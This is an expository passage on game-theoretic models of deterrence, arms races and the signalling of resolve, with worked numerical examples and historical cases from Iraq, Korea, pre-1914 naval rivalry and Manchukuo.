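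The example assumes that detection comes in time and never gives a false alarm. Sensors that often mistook civilian plants for weapons plants could cause attacks instead of preventing them. The rival also has to believe that it would have found a programme if there were one. Iraq in 2003 shows how hard that can be. The United States suspected Iraq of hiding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and Iraq had spent years obstructing inspectors and giving false accounts of what it had. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no revived nuclear programme. The United States treated the lack of evidence as a sign of concealment and invaded the following March, but the stockpiles it expected did not exist.

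### When skill at limited strikes backfires

Saddam Hussein could not have expected to win a war against the United States after his defeat in 1991. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020, a working paper published in 2022 as *When Capabilities Backfire*) suggests that American skill at small military operations encouraged him to risk obstruction anyway. Schram calls such operations "hassling", meaning limited attacks that slow a rival's growth in power without a full war. In 2007, for example, Israel disabled Syrian air defences with a cyberattack and bombed a reactor that Syria was building.

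In the model, a rising state chooses how much to invest in a project that would improve its chance of winning a later war. The other state sees the investment and can accept it, hassle the rising state, or go to war. The other state is either more or less capable of hassling, and only it knows which. The rising state can see the other state's past operations, but not its secret cyberweapons or its willingness to use them.

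A state that uses hassling to reduce the gain from the project by h loses h²/F in doing so, where F measures its ability to hassle. Its best choice is h = F/2, which leaves it better off by F/4. It will therefore tolerate an investment up to the two sides' combined losses from a war plus F/4, but prefers war to anything larger. The rising state must then choose between a cautious investment that even the less able type would tolerate and a bold one that would lead that type to declare war.

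Schram gives two examples in which the combined cost of war is 0.5. The less able type has a probability of 0.5 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The table shows what happens when the state becomes publicly better at hassling, with payoffs calculated from Schram's figures.

| | First example, before | First example, after | Second example, before | Second example, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F of the less able type | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
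| F of the more able type | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Cautious investment | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.65 |
| Bold investment | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.675 | 0.825 |
| The rising state's choice | Cautious | Cautious | Cautious | Bold |
| Chance of war | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Payoff of the less able type | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Payoff of the more able type | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Payoff of the rising state | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.395 | 0.24 |

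In the first example, the improvement makes the state more predictable because its two types are now nearly alike. Before, the rival invested less than it could have against the more able type, for fear of provoking the less able one. Now it can invest more without risking war. In the second example, the improvement widens the gap between the two limits, so a bold investment now brings the rival enough extra gain to justify a one-in-five chance of war. In both examples, the rising state ends up worse off because it faces more hassling.

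Schram proves that these are the only two ways a public improvement can backfire in the model. Many improvements don't backfire. A state so good at hassling that it could destroy any project with almost no effort or loss might deter its rivals from starting one. An improvement never hurts its owner while it stays secret. Schram also finds that better hassling doesn't backfire if it comes with better prospects in a full war, and suggests, as a rule of thumb, buying weapons that improve both.

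That reassurance depends on a strict definition, under which an improvement counts as a failure of deterrence only if at least one type loses from it and none gains. Suppose the improvement in the second example also raised the state's war payoff from 0.40 to 0.401. The less able type would gain 0.001, so the improvement would no longer count as a failure. But the more able type's payoff would still fall from 0.45 to 0.401, the average payoff would fall from 0.44 to 0.401, and the one-in-five chance of war would remain. A general staff following the rule of thumb would need a much larger improvement in its prospects for a full war to be reassured.

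Schram applies the emboldening result to Iraq. In December 1998 the United States bombed Iraq for four days, in Operation Desert Fox, over its treatment of weapons inspectors. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike, and that he worried more about inspectors exposing Iraq's weaknesses to Iran. A captured leader has reasons to lie, but recordings of Iraqi meetings also contain predictions that the Americans would use air power and avoid sending troops. This is decent evidence that Saddam underestimated the chance of an invasion, but weaker evidence that American skill at bombing was the reason. His fear of Iran alone might have led him to obstruct inspections, and the adviser who predicted air strikes cited America's bad experience in Somalia as a reason. Saddam also let the inspectors back in once an invasion looked likely, which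 suggests that the threat of war could still change his behavior. Schram concedes that nobody can know what Saddam would have done if the United States had been worse at limited strikes.

The same capability can prevent larger wars. Schram (2021), in *Hassling*, presents limited operations as a way for a state to slow a rival's rise without fighting a preventive war. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, argue that limited conflict can also help potential adversaries make credible assurances and build trust. Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2024), in *The Shadow of Deterrence*, point out that a limited attack by a challenger may mean deterrence has partly worked, because the challenger may have held back for fear of something worse. Whether the capability helps depends largely on whether the rival has already decided how far to go. If the rival's project is under way, a state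 is better off being able to bomb it than having to choose between war and acceptance. But a rival that is still deciding may start the project because it expects only bombing rather than war.

### Why preventive wars are rare

*Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict* notes that states rise and decline all the time, and that most of these changes don't lead to war. The models leave out or assume away much of what keeps these changes from leading to war.

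Declining states usually don't know how far they will decline. Models of war usually assume that states foresee shifts in power, but in *Peaceful Uncertainty* states estimate them from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in that model, but less often than earlier models predicted. The two-period example shows why. With q at 0.6, suppose the state's odds may fall by 0.5 but will otherwise stay the same. If the other side offers everything today, the state should fight only if it is more than 80 per cent sure of the fall, and few intelligence agencies would claim that much confidence about a rival's strength ten years ahead.

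An attack may also fail, or succeed only for a while. In the two-period model, a state that has been offered everything today fights only if it is already more likely than not to win, because its odds cannot fall by more than q. The declining state in the example would also do better to wait, even with Δ at 0.5, if a beaten rival had more than roughly a one-in-five chance of recovering by the second period. However large the shift, Powell's condition cannot hold if a war would destroy half of everything at stake, and a nuclear war could easily do that.

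The strongest reason to expect peace may be that a state can often choose to rise more slowly. A government can't easily promise to stop its economy growing, but it can buy fewer missiles, deliver them over ten years instead of one, or choose types that can't reach a neighbour's retaliatory forces. If Debs and Monteiro are right, a state that knows its rival is watching will hold back voluntarily. A visible surplus should therefore lead to war mainly when its owner misjudges how much the rival will tolerate, as the rising state may do in Schram's second example. If the surplus stays within what the rival will tolerate, a frightened neighbour is more likely to start buying its own missiles than to attack.

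## How extra capability leads rivals to arm

The number of missiles the neighbour needs to deter an attack depends partly on how many the defender has. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker has at least R times as many missiles as its target. If R is 3 and the defender has 300 missiles that can reach the neighbour, the neighbour needs more than 100 to deter an attack. If the defender buys 150 more, the neighbour's deterrence threshold rises by half, to 150, even if the neighbour only wants to avoid being attacked.

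When R is 1.5, the same purchase raises the neighbour's threshold from 200 to 300. In both cases the two states can still be safe at the same time, because with 450 missiles each, neither has enough to attack. They cannot both be safe if R falls below 1, as it might if a surprise strike could destroy most of the target's missiles on the ground. At R = 0.75, the neighbour needs more than 600 missiles to be safe from the defender's 450. The defender then needs more than 800 to be safe from 600, and no pair of numbers makes both states safe.

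The threshold also depends on which missiles the neighbour counts. Short-range missiles that can only cover the beaches would not raise it if the neighbour could be sure of their range. Otherwise, the neighbour has to plan as though all 450 could hit its ports.

### Jervis's four cases

Jervis combined the same two variables, whether attack is easier than defence and whether a rival can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, into four cases. The examples here are weapons that roughly fit each case.

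| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can't tell the weapons apart | Most dangerous: land-based missiles with several warheads each | Milder dilemma: machine guns |
| Rivals can tell the weapons apart | No dilemma, but aggression is tempting: siege cannon | Safest: fixed fortresses |

A missile with ten nuclear warheads can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which gives the side that fires first an advantage. The same missile can also deter an attack, so buying it reveals little about the buyer's plans. Machine guns stopped most attacks on the Western Front, but an advancing army could also use them to hold the ground it had taken. A rival therefore had some reason to worry about a large order of machine guns, though it could restore its safety with a smaller order of its own. Jervis thought most of history resembled the machine-gun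 case.

Siege cannon were excellent for taking a castle but of limited use for defending one. A lord who only wanted to keep his own castle could therefore do without them and treat a neighbour's purchase as a warning, though he still had to prepare for a neighbour who bought them. Fortresses can't advance into another state's territory, so a state that surrounds itself with them causes little alarm.

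Real weapons fit the table less neatly. A fortress can free troops to attack elsewhere. Germany's western fortifications helped it hold off France in 1939 while it invaded Poland. Nuclear weapons also reverse some of the usual "offensive" and "defensive" labels. Jervis treats submarine-launched missiles aimed at cities as stabilizing, because they can be used to retaliate but in 1978 were too inaccurate to destroy missiles in silos. A system for shooting down missiles looks defensive, but it could protect an attacker from retaliation.

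### Where an arms race stops

The four cases help explain how much a surplus alarms a rival, but not how much the two sides will then arm. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, models two states that each decide in every period whether to build a unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack. Arms accumulate and never wear out. Earlier models lacked at least one of these features. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, states cannot accumulate weapons or attack with them.

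In the simplest version, an attacker wins for certain if it has at least R times its target's arms, and the winner takes over the loser for good. Suppose the two sides have a units each. A state that breaks out, by building once when its rival does not, raises the ratio of forces to (a + 1)/a. The breakout is useless if that ratio is still below R, which happens when

a > 1/(R − 1).

| R | First stable level, in units each | Ratio after a one-period breakout |
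|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 1.20 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1.09 |

Two identical states that start with nothing both build up to this level, then stop because one more unit matters less when both sides already have many. Before that point, a state that failed to build would lose everything. As R approaches 1, the stable level rises without limit, and at 1 the race never ends.

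A "unit" here is whatever a state can build before its rival notices and responds. If R is 1.5 and a state can add 100 missiles unnoticed, both sides stop at 300. If better monitoring cuts that number to 50, they can stop at 150. Agreements to limit AI face a similar breakout problem.

Now suppose R is 1.5, both states have reached the stable level of 3, and one of them builds a fourth unit. It still can't attack, because 4 to 3 is not enough. But one more unanswered unit would make it 5 to 3, which is enough, so the rival needs a fourth unit too. In general, the rival needs more than (a + 1)/R units against a state with a units. When defence is strong, a small surplus may require no response. For example, at R = 3, a rival with 2 units is safe against either 3 or 4.

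A larger lead can be far more dangerous than a small one. Suppose a unit costs half of one period's income, conquest adds 80 per cent to the winner's income, and each state values next period at 90 per cent of this one. With R still at 1.5, a state ahead by 5 units to 4 must add one unit that its rival doesn't match before it can attack. As with a secret weapons programme, neither side can settle on a predictable policy, because building is worthwhile only if the rival doesn't answer it. Fearon's formulas give a 93 per cent chance that the weaker state builds and a 0.6 per cent chance that the stronger one does, so the risk of war in any one period is about 1 in 2,500. At 5 to 3, where the stronger state can already attack, the risk is above 99 per cent.

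Fearon suggests reading the probabilities as uncertainty about whether the other side's leaders are the kind who will gamble that their rival stops building, since governments don't decide at random whether to order missiles.

### When the race isn't worth running

Real attackers can't be certain of winning, so Fearon also considers a version in which a bigger arsenal only improves the odds. With the costs and gains above, and odds of winning equal to the ratio of forces, two states that start unarmed again build three units each and stop. If the odds instead rise with the square of that ratio, the first stable level is six units each, and states that start unarmed would rather fight at even odds than pay for the build-up. If they start with four or five units each, they have already paid most of the expense, and they build the rest without fighting. The danger of war in this version comes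 from expecting an expensive arms race, and a greater offensive advantage increases it because the states must build more before they can stop.

States behave less predictably when they differ. In one variant, one state values conquest and the other wants only to be safe. The safe outcome is that only the security seeker builds, which happens at the first level of arms at least 97 per cent of the time in Fearon's five numerical examples. War follows in roughly 0.2 to 1.6 per cent of cases. The risk is highest in an example where the greedy state gains less from conquest than in the previous one, because the security seeker becomes more willing to risk not building. If both states build in that example, the chance that the next step ends in war rises to 46 per cent.

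The security seeker never ends a peaceful race with fewer arms than the greedy state, and usually has more. A larger arsenal is therefore poor evidence of aggressive aims, at least when both sides build at the same speed. If one side builds faster, it ends up with more. When conquest adds 80 per cent to income and the odds of winning equal the ratio of forces, two states that start unarmed go to war in the first period if one can build more than 25 per cent faster than the other. Fearon labels this part of the analysis preliminary, and few rivals start with no arms.

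A state may also arm without thinking its rival is probably greedy. In a version of the model where each state knows only its own aims, each has one unit of arms and the stable level is two. With the same cost of arms and the same weight on the future, a security seeker builds if it sees more than about an 8 per cent chance that the other is greedy. Both states then build regardless of their aims, so neither learns about the other's aims from the build-up. Better monitoring makes each round smaller and cheaper, so security seekers are more willing to build, but the race stops at a lower level.

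Arms control has little to offer states below the first stable level. A state that loses a war may not get the chance to punish the other side for cheating, and the usual argument from the repeated prisoner's dilemma relies on that later punishment. Fearon sees more use for arms control once states have armed beyond what they need. Suppose both states have four units, although three each would now be stable, and a state with four would beat a state with three often enough to make war worthwhile. Neither can safely give up a unit alone, but if keeping weapons costs money, both would gain from giving one up together.

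### The burden of deterrence

In the 2011 draft of Fearon's (2018) *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, states use arms to conquer or to prevent conquest. The published article adds that arms affect who gets what in other disputes, so states have a reason to build them even when nobody is about to attack. States can agree to compete less, but each must keep enough arms to make attacking it unattractive, a limit Fearon calls the "war constraint."

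The constraint tightens as arms become more expensive to maintain, as Eisenhower feared in his letter to Dulles. In a simpler example, each state has an income of 1 per period and spends a share of it on arms for as long as there is peace. If they fight, the winner gets 1.5 per period and no longer needs arms, while the loser gets nothing. A state that spends 10 per cent of its income on arms has 0.9 left in peacetime, so it prefers war only if its chance of winning is above 0.9/1.5, or 60 per cent. If it spends 40 per cent, it has 0.6 left and the threshold falls to 40 per cent. Once it spends more than a quarter of its income on arms, it prefers war even with a 50 per cent chance of winning.

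A surplus can therefore provoke an arms race even between two states that know each other's aims perfectly. If the defender arms more, its neighbour has to spend more on deterrence and gets less out of peace, so the defender has to spend still more to deter it. Fearon distinguishes this loop from the standard security dilemma, which depends on doubt about the other side's aims. In a correction to the article, Fearon also notes that when one state comes to value territory more, the other tends to arm more.

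### Could stronger offence leave states better off?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe extend Fearon's 2018 model and argue that greater offensive advantage lowers welfare only up to a point. Beyond that point welfare rises again, so the relationship is U-shaped. Welfare is highest when defence is strong, because states can deter each other with little spending on arms. It is second highest when offence is strong, and lowest in between.

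On the falling side of the U, states remain at peace but pay more and more for deterrence, until they would rather fight. Once war is unavoidable, stronger offence helps states partly by reducing the benefit of a larger army. If m measures offensive advantage, an attacker with arms x beats a defender with arms y with probability mx/(mx + y). When the two sides start with equal arms and m is 1, an attacker that adds 10 per cent to its arms raises its chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points. When m is 10, the gain is less than 1 point, because the advantage of attacking already matters more than numbers. States that care enough about present consumption therefore spend less on the war.

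Stronger offence also shortens wars. Bressler and colleagues treat a war as a series of operations, each with a 1/(m + 1) chance of ending in stalemate, where m rises as offence gets stronger. The expected number of operations is then (m + 1)/m, which is four when m is one-third, two when m is 1, and about 1.1 when m is 10. The draft's formula for the cost of a war inverts this fraction, which would make the cost rise as offence improved, but its verbal argument follows the correct version.

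After the war there is only one state, so nobody needs arms for deterrence any more. The main historical illustration is Japan, where more than a century of civil war ended in the late sixteenth century after warlords learned to use siege cannon and large permanent armies. The peaceful Edo period lasted until 1868. But Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had unified the country by 1590, had perhaps the most powerful army in the world and no domestic enemy left. He had also promised his followers new conquests. In 1592 he invaded Korea, starting a war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Bressler and colleagues cite the invasion as an example of a peace that had become too costly to maintain. It also shows a limitation of models with only two states, in which the winner has nobody left to attack.

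Several assumptions have to hold for the U shape to appear. The gains from victory have to exceed the losses from war, which they may not when both sides have nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike. The two states have to be identical and fully informed, including about whether offence has the advantage. Governments have often misjudged this, as Germany did when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. The model also sets the loser's payoff after the war at zero, however the new rulers treat its people. Bressler and colleagues add that a voluntary union would be better than conquest and that conquest may entrench a bad regime. Even if all the assumptions hold, the argument is about long-run welfare. Stronger offence still makes war more likely, so the argument would not reassure a neighbour that expects to lose.

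### Do arms races precede wars?

In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. He multiplied the two sides' rates of growth in military spending over the decade before each dispute and classed the highest scores as arms races. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82 per cent) led to war, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 per cent).

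Much of that gap came from the way Wallace counted. He split the world wars into pairs of states, so a single war could appear many times. He also multiplied the two states' growth rates, so one state arming very fast could look like a race. In a 1983 reply, Paul Diehl combined the linked pairs, which left 86 disputes, and counted a build-up as mutual only if both sides had raised spending by an average of at least 8 per cent a year for three years. War followed 3 of the 12 disputes that came after a mutual build-up (25 per cent) and 10 of the other 74 (14 per cent). Because only 12 disputes followed a mutual build-up, two more wars would have raised the first figure to 42 per cent.

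Later researchers mostly found a link between arms races and escalation, though a weaker one than Wallace's. Susan Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, compared the competing measures and samples and concluded that the relationship was real, but major-power disputes in the nuclear era did not fit it well. As Fearon points out, these studies usually find only 20 to 30 arms races between major powers from 1816 to the end of the Cold War. A few coding decisions can therefore still change the result. Studies that start from disputes also leave out any arms race that deterred disputes altogether. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by following pairs of rivals over time, and found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011), in *Just Part of the Game?*, found that the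 effect depended heavily on the rivalry in which the race took place.

States arm when they expect war, so war can follow arms races more often even if the races don't cause it. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of rivals, 20 are bitter enemies with a 50 per cent chance of war, and 80 are on better terms, with a 5 per cent chance. Sixteen of the bitter pairs and eight of the others have arms races, which make no difference to the risk. War will still follow 35 per cent of the races and only about 7 per cent of the cases without one. Even if racing halved the risk of war, war would follow 17.5 per cent of the races, and a researcher who only compared the two groups would conclude that arms races were dangerous. Controlling for rivalry helps, but no data set records everything leaders knew or feared when they ordered weapons.

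Charles Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, judges an arms race by whether the state could have chosen a better policy. Arming may be a state's best policy against a greedy rival, even if war follows, because restraint would have made war or defeat more likely. Glaser considers a build-up dangerous when it is suboptimal, meaning that the state would have been safer with fewer or different arms once its rival had responded. The defender's second batch of missiles fails this test if the neighbour can match it at a reasonable price and both end up less secure. It may pass if the neighbour was going to arm anyway.

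One side in an arms race can have better reason to arm than the other. Before 1914, Britain had good reason to outbuild the German fleet, but Germany had a weaker case for starting the race. Its naval buildup helped push Britain closer to France and Russia, and by 1912 German leaders were moving money back to the army while the British navy was still ahead.

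## How states respond when resolve is unequal or uncertain

Britain won the naval race partly because it cared more about winning. In a speech in Glasgow in February 1912, Winston Churchill, then navy minister, called the British fleet a necessity and the German fleet more of a luxury. Germans were furious, but he was making much the same point Grey had made to Edward VII.

A state that cares more about what is in dispute can also deter a stronger one. In Schram's model, a defender that values the island at 4 needs only a 20 per cent chance of winning to deter a neighbour that values it at 1. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the forces, the neighbour needs more than four times the defender's forces to make a challenge worthwhile. A defender with 30 units therefore doesn't need to respond if the neighbour builds up from 60 units to 120. Beyond that, it can restore deterrence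 by adding one unit for every four the neighbour adds.

Extra capability does nothing for a defender in this position, because the neighbour would not attack anyway. It may even remove the defender's advantage by making the neighbour care more about the island. For example, a neighbour that wanted the island out of pride may come to fear it as a base once it holds missiles that can reach the neighbour's ports. If the island's value to the neighbour rises from 1 to 4, the defender needs an 80 per cent chance of winning to deter an attack, instead of 20 per cent. A defender with 30 units of capability facing a neighbour with 90 would have to grow twelvefold to reach that chance. Schram's model does not include this effect, because it treats each side's valuation as fixed.

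In Korea in 1950, China was much weaker than the United States but cared more about what happened on its own border. On 3 October, Chinese premier Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. Washington largely dismissed the warning as a bluff. Roughly 200,000 Chinese soldiers crossed the Yalu River, moving at night and hiding by day, and began attacking in late October. China's resolve did not deter the United States because Washington doubted it. Revealing the army might have removed that doubt, but China kept it hidden so that it could attack by surprise.

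### Threats that cost money

A state can threaten to fight whether or not it would. Theorists usually distinguish two ways to make a threat more believable than words alone. A state can sink costs, spending money it can't recover, which makes sense only if it cares about the dispute. Or it can tie its hands, for example with a public promise that voters would punish its leaders for breaking. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that mobilising troops does both. The state can't recover the money it spends on mobilising, and the troops improve its odds in a war, which makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down.

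In Slantchev's model, the defender first decides how much to spend on mobilisation. The challenger, which alone knows how much it wants the territory, then drops its claim or mobilises too. If it mobilises, the defender gives way or stands firm, and if the defender stands firm, the challenger backs down or attacks. The defender could also attack first, but it never gains from this in the main version, where defence has a slight advantage. If there is a war, each side's chance of winning is close to its share of the forces.

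The challenger has already paid for its forces when it makes its last decision, so it attacks if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the territory, is at least the cost of fighting. Suppose the territory is worth 0.5 to it and fighting costs 0.1. With a 15 per cent chance of winning, it would gain 0.075 on average from an attack, which is less than the cost, so it backs down. If it mobilises enough to raise its chance to 30 per cent, the average gain rises to 0.15 and it will fight, so mobilising has made its threat to attack credible.

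Slantchev gives three numerical examples in which the territory is worth 0.6 to the defender and fighting costs the defender 0.2. The territory's value to the challenger is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The examples differ only in the challenger's cost of fighting.

| Challenger's cost of fighting | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender spends | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Chance that the defender keeps the territory without war | 36% | over 99% | 33% |
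| Chance of war | 19% | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that the defender gives up the territory | 45% | under 1% | 67% |
| Defender's expected payoff | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The defender is most likely to give up the territory when war would hurt the challenger most. It could keep it by spending heavily, as it does in the middle column, but against the weaker challenger it does slightly better by spending little and accepting the likely loss.

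This low spending makes bluffing possible. In the last column, any challenger that values the territory at more than 0.33 spends 0.33 on its forces, and the defender gives way. Challengers that value it at between 0.33 and 0.42 are bluffing, because they would back down if the defender stood firm. The defender knows there is a 13 per cent chance of a bluff, but it doesn't test the challenger because it would now have less than a one-in-five chance of winning a war. It could have kept out all the bluffers by spending about 0.28 at the start, but this would have cost more than it was worth.

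In earlier models with only sunk costs or only tied hands, bluffing did not occur. If tying its hands cost nothing, a resolved state could make its threat so strong that no bluffer would copy it. But mobilisation costs money, so a resolved challenger stops once its forces are large enough to make the defender give way, and some bluffers can also afford forces of that size.

### Why peace can take larger forces than war

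When fighting costs the challenger only 0.01, nobody bluffs, but there may be a war. A challenger that values the territory below 0.36 does nothing. One that values it above 0.55 spends about 0.50 on forces, and the defender gives way without a fight. A challenger in between won't spend that much to win peacefully. It spends between 0.05 and 0.12, enough for a reasonable chance of winning in battle, and attacks. Winning peacefully therefore takes at least four times the forces that the challenger would use in a war.

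The defender can also end up at war because it spent too little. If it knew that the territory was worth exactly 0.5 to the challenger, it would spend about 0.37 and the challenger would not attack. Since it doesn't know, it spends 0.25, and this challenger attacks. Spending 0.37 would have made the defender's threat to fight credible. Before spending anything, the defender would rather give up the territory than fight, even with the best forces it could choose. But once it had spent 0.37, it would lose that whole amount by giving up, and only about 0.05 overall by fighting.

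This is the best formal argument for having larger forces than a war would require. A state that buys only what it needs to fight well may end up in a war. Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, adds that rich and powerful states may have to mobilise far more than a dispute seems to justify, and compares this to "shooting flies with an elephant gun". Doubt about resolve has raised the deterrence threshold, and the state needs these forces to reach it, so they are not strictly surplus capability.

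But a larger force doesn't always make peace more likely. The next table applies Slantchev's formulas to the challenger whose cost of fighting is 0.01, as the defender's spending varies.

| Defender spends | Challenger stays at home | War | Defender gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 0 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 36% | 19% | 45% |
| 0.37 | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| 0.45 | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 77% | 23% | 0 |
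| 0.80 | over 99% | under 1% | 0 |

Higher spending by the defender, up to about 0.45, protects the territory better but makes war more likely, because it makes a peaceful victory too expensive for some challengers that still prefer war to leaving the territory alone. Ruling out war takes spending of about 0.80, more than the territory is worth to the defender. The defender's expected payoff is about 0.015 if it spends 0.25 and 0.012 if it spends 0.45, so a small misjudgment could double the risk of war while barely lowering its expected payoff.

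A state can also build a large force because it dreads war. In another of Slantchev's simulations, the defender values the territory at almost 1 and its own cost of fighting gradually rises. At first the defender spends more on its forces, because it will pay more to avoid a war. Eventually deterrence costs too much, and it cuts its forces sharply. A neighbour watching the first stage might easily mistake the defender's fear for aggression.

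The model leaves out what this mistake could lead to. As in Schram's deterrence game, a challenger that does not challenge is safe. The two states also cannot divide the territory or negotiate over it, though doing so might prevent some of these wars.

### Proving resolve with forces or with nuclear risk

In Powell's model of nuclear brinkmanship, a defender shows its resolve by making a nuclear disaster more likely if there is a war. The defender faces this added risk only if war breaks out, so one that cares little about the disputed island could make the same threat. The threat is therefore evidence of resolve only if war sometimes follows. In Schram's model, a defender can instead show its resolve by buying conventional forces. It pays for these even if peace holds, so a resolved defender can show its resolve without going to war.

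Suppose the challenger doesn't know whether the defender values the island at 2 or at 5. Forces costing 1.5 would deter the challenger if it were sure the defender would use them. But a defender that values the island at 2 would also spend 1.5 to keep it, even if it had no intention of fighting. To prove its resolve, a defender that values the island at 5 has to spend slightly more than 2, which is more than the island is worth to the less resolved defender. It then keeps an island worth 5 for about 2. The extra 0.5 serves only to convince the challenger, so an observer who already knew the defender's valuation would consider it waste.

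The defender doesn't always need this proof. Schram finds that in other cases, a less resolved defender copies a resolved one and the challenger attacks neither. If the challenger wants the island badly enough, it attacks whichever defender it faces.

Schram concludes that a defender wanting to show resolve without a war should use conventional forces instead of nuclear risk. The advice is sensible within the model, but it rests on comparing two models with different assumptions, and no government has tested the two methods side by side. The strength of the signal also depends on what the forces cost the defender. If a rich state can station an extra division on the island for almost nothing, doing so is little evidence of how much it cares. To prove its resolve, it may then have to buy so much that it frightens the neighbour.

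### The promise that goes with the threat

Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus's *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017) studies a state that must make both its threat and its assurance believable. Strength makes the threat easier to believe but the assurance harder to believe.

A small calculation shows how the two can pull against each other. Let r be the chance that the rival expects to be attacked if it refuses, and s the chance that it expects to be attacked even if it complies. An attack would do it H in harm, and complying costs it x. It complies if

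(r − s)H > x.

If H is 50 and x is 10, the gap between r and s has to be more than 20 percentage points for the rival to comply. Suppose the threatening state is fairly weak, so that r is 40 per cent and s is 10 per cent. The gap is 30 points, so the rival complies. After a build-up, r rises to 90 per cent, but s rises to 75 per cent because the rival now thinks an attack is likely even if it complies. Its belief in the threat has more than doubled, but it refuses because complying would reduce the chance of an attack by only 15 points.

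Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. Eight years later, NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. The strikes were a response to his attacks on an uprising, and the programme had been far from producing a weapon. North Korea nevertheless said in 2011 that the bargain had been a trick to disarm Libya before an invasion. The claim helped North Korea justify keeping its own weapons, but a frightened government might also have believed it.

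A state's fear of its rival can sometimes help it deter that rival. In *Fear, Appeasement, and the Effectiveness of Deterrence*, Ron Gurantz and Alexander Hirsch (2017) argue that a threat to fight over something minor can be credible if the defender fears what the challenger will do next. The defender may treat a minor provocation as a test of the challenger's aims.

Suppose a challenger could seize an uninhabited islet near the island. The defender thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the challenger is planning a larger war in any case. The defender would lose 5 by fighting over the islet. It would lose 1 by letting the islet go if the challenger wants nothing more, but 20 if the challenger is planning the larger war. Based only on its original 10 per cent estimate, the defender would expect to lose 2.9 by letting the islet go, so it wouldn't fight.

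Now suppose the islet is worth 1 to a harmless challenger, which would lose 10 in a war. If it expects the defender to fight, it leaves the islet alone. Only a challenger already planning a war would then take it, so taking it reveals the challenger's aims and gives the defender good reason to fight. But if harmless challengers expected the defender to let the islet go, they would take it too. The defender would then learn nothing from the seizure and would let the islet go.

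Gurantz and Hirsch apply their argument to the Turkish Straits crisis of 1946, when the Soviet Union demanded a share in the defence of the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. President Truman decided to support Turkey even at the risk of war, partly because he and his advisers saw the demand as a step towards Soviet control of the whole region. The Soviet Union later stopped pressing the demand.

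Gurantz and Hirsch focus on the defender's fear, but the challenger's fear can undermine deterrence. Suppose the defender's new missiles frighten a harmless challenger into wanting a radar station on the islet to protect its ports. It expects to lose 12 if it leaves the ports exposed and 10 in a war, so it takes the islet whatever the defender threatens. The defender can then no longer tell from the seizure whether the challenger is frightened or aggressive, and its estimate that the challenger is aggressive stays at 10 per cent. Although the missiles have made the defender better able to fight, it is now less willing to do so, and its threat loses credibility.

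### Evidence from 58 crises

Signorino and Tarar, in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, examine 58 crises between 1885 and 1983 in which an attacker threatened a state and a defender tried to protect it. The attacker went ahead in 24 of them. In their statistical model, the attacker first decides whether to attack, based partly on how likely it thinks the defender is to fight, and the defender then decides whether to fight. Earlier studies usually estimated how one factor, such as larger forces, affected deterrence's chance of success, without modeling this sequence.

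They find that deterrence becomes steadily more likely to succeed as the military balance shifts towards the defender and its ally, but that the risk of war first rises and then falls. They estimate outcomes in three hypothetical crises with no alliance, no nuclear weapons and little else in the defender's favour.

| Forces of the defender and its ally, relative to the attacker's | Deterrence succeeds | War | Defender gives way |
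|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0 | 2% | 98% |
| 0.75 | about 0 | 96% | 4% |
| 1.25 | 76% | 24% | about 0 |

The defender doesn't fight when it has half the attacker's strength. At three-quarters, it will fight, but the attacker isn't yet deterred. This matches the two conditions for deterrence in Schram's model. Military strength doesn't explain the whole difference, because the defender also trades more with its ally and sells it more arms from row to row. But Signorino and Tarar find the same rise and fall when they vary only the forces at the front or only those in reserve.

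Signorino and Tarar illustrate the result with two disputes between the Soviet Union and Japan over the border of Manchukuo, the state that Japan controlled in north-eastern China. In June 1937, Soviet troops occupied islands in the Amur River. Japan matched their numbers there, and the Soviet troops left. In July 1938, the Soviet Union occupied a hill at Changkufeng, near the Korean border. Japan sent only 10,000 troops against 20,000 Soviet troops, the Soviet Union refused to back down, and fighting followed. Signorino and Tarar's model, estimated without these two crises, still predicted successful deterrence in 1937 and a 97 per cent chance of war in 1938.

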